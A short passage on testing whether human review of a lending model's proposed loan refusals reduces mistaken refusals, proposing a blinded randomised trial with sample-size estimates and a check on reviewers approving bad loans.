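A lender could test more clearly whether human review prevents mistaken refusals by running a randomised trial. Where the law allows automated refusals with review on request, the lender could randomly choose some of the model's proposed refusals for review before they take effect and let the rest take effect immediately. Applicants in both groups could still request a review afterwards. Independent underwriters would then examine a sample from each group without knowing the model's recommendation or the outcome. If 10% of proposed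 refusals were mistaken and went uncorrected in the group without prior review, the lender would need about 430 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5% with prior review, and about 3,200 in each group to detect a fall to 8%.

The lender would also have to count the bad loans that reviewers approved, because a reviewer could eliminate wrongful refusals by approving everyone. The underwriters could be wrong too, but such a trial would still give much better evidence of whether compulsory review helps customers than a signature on every file.
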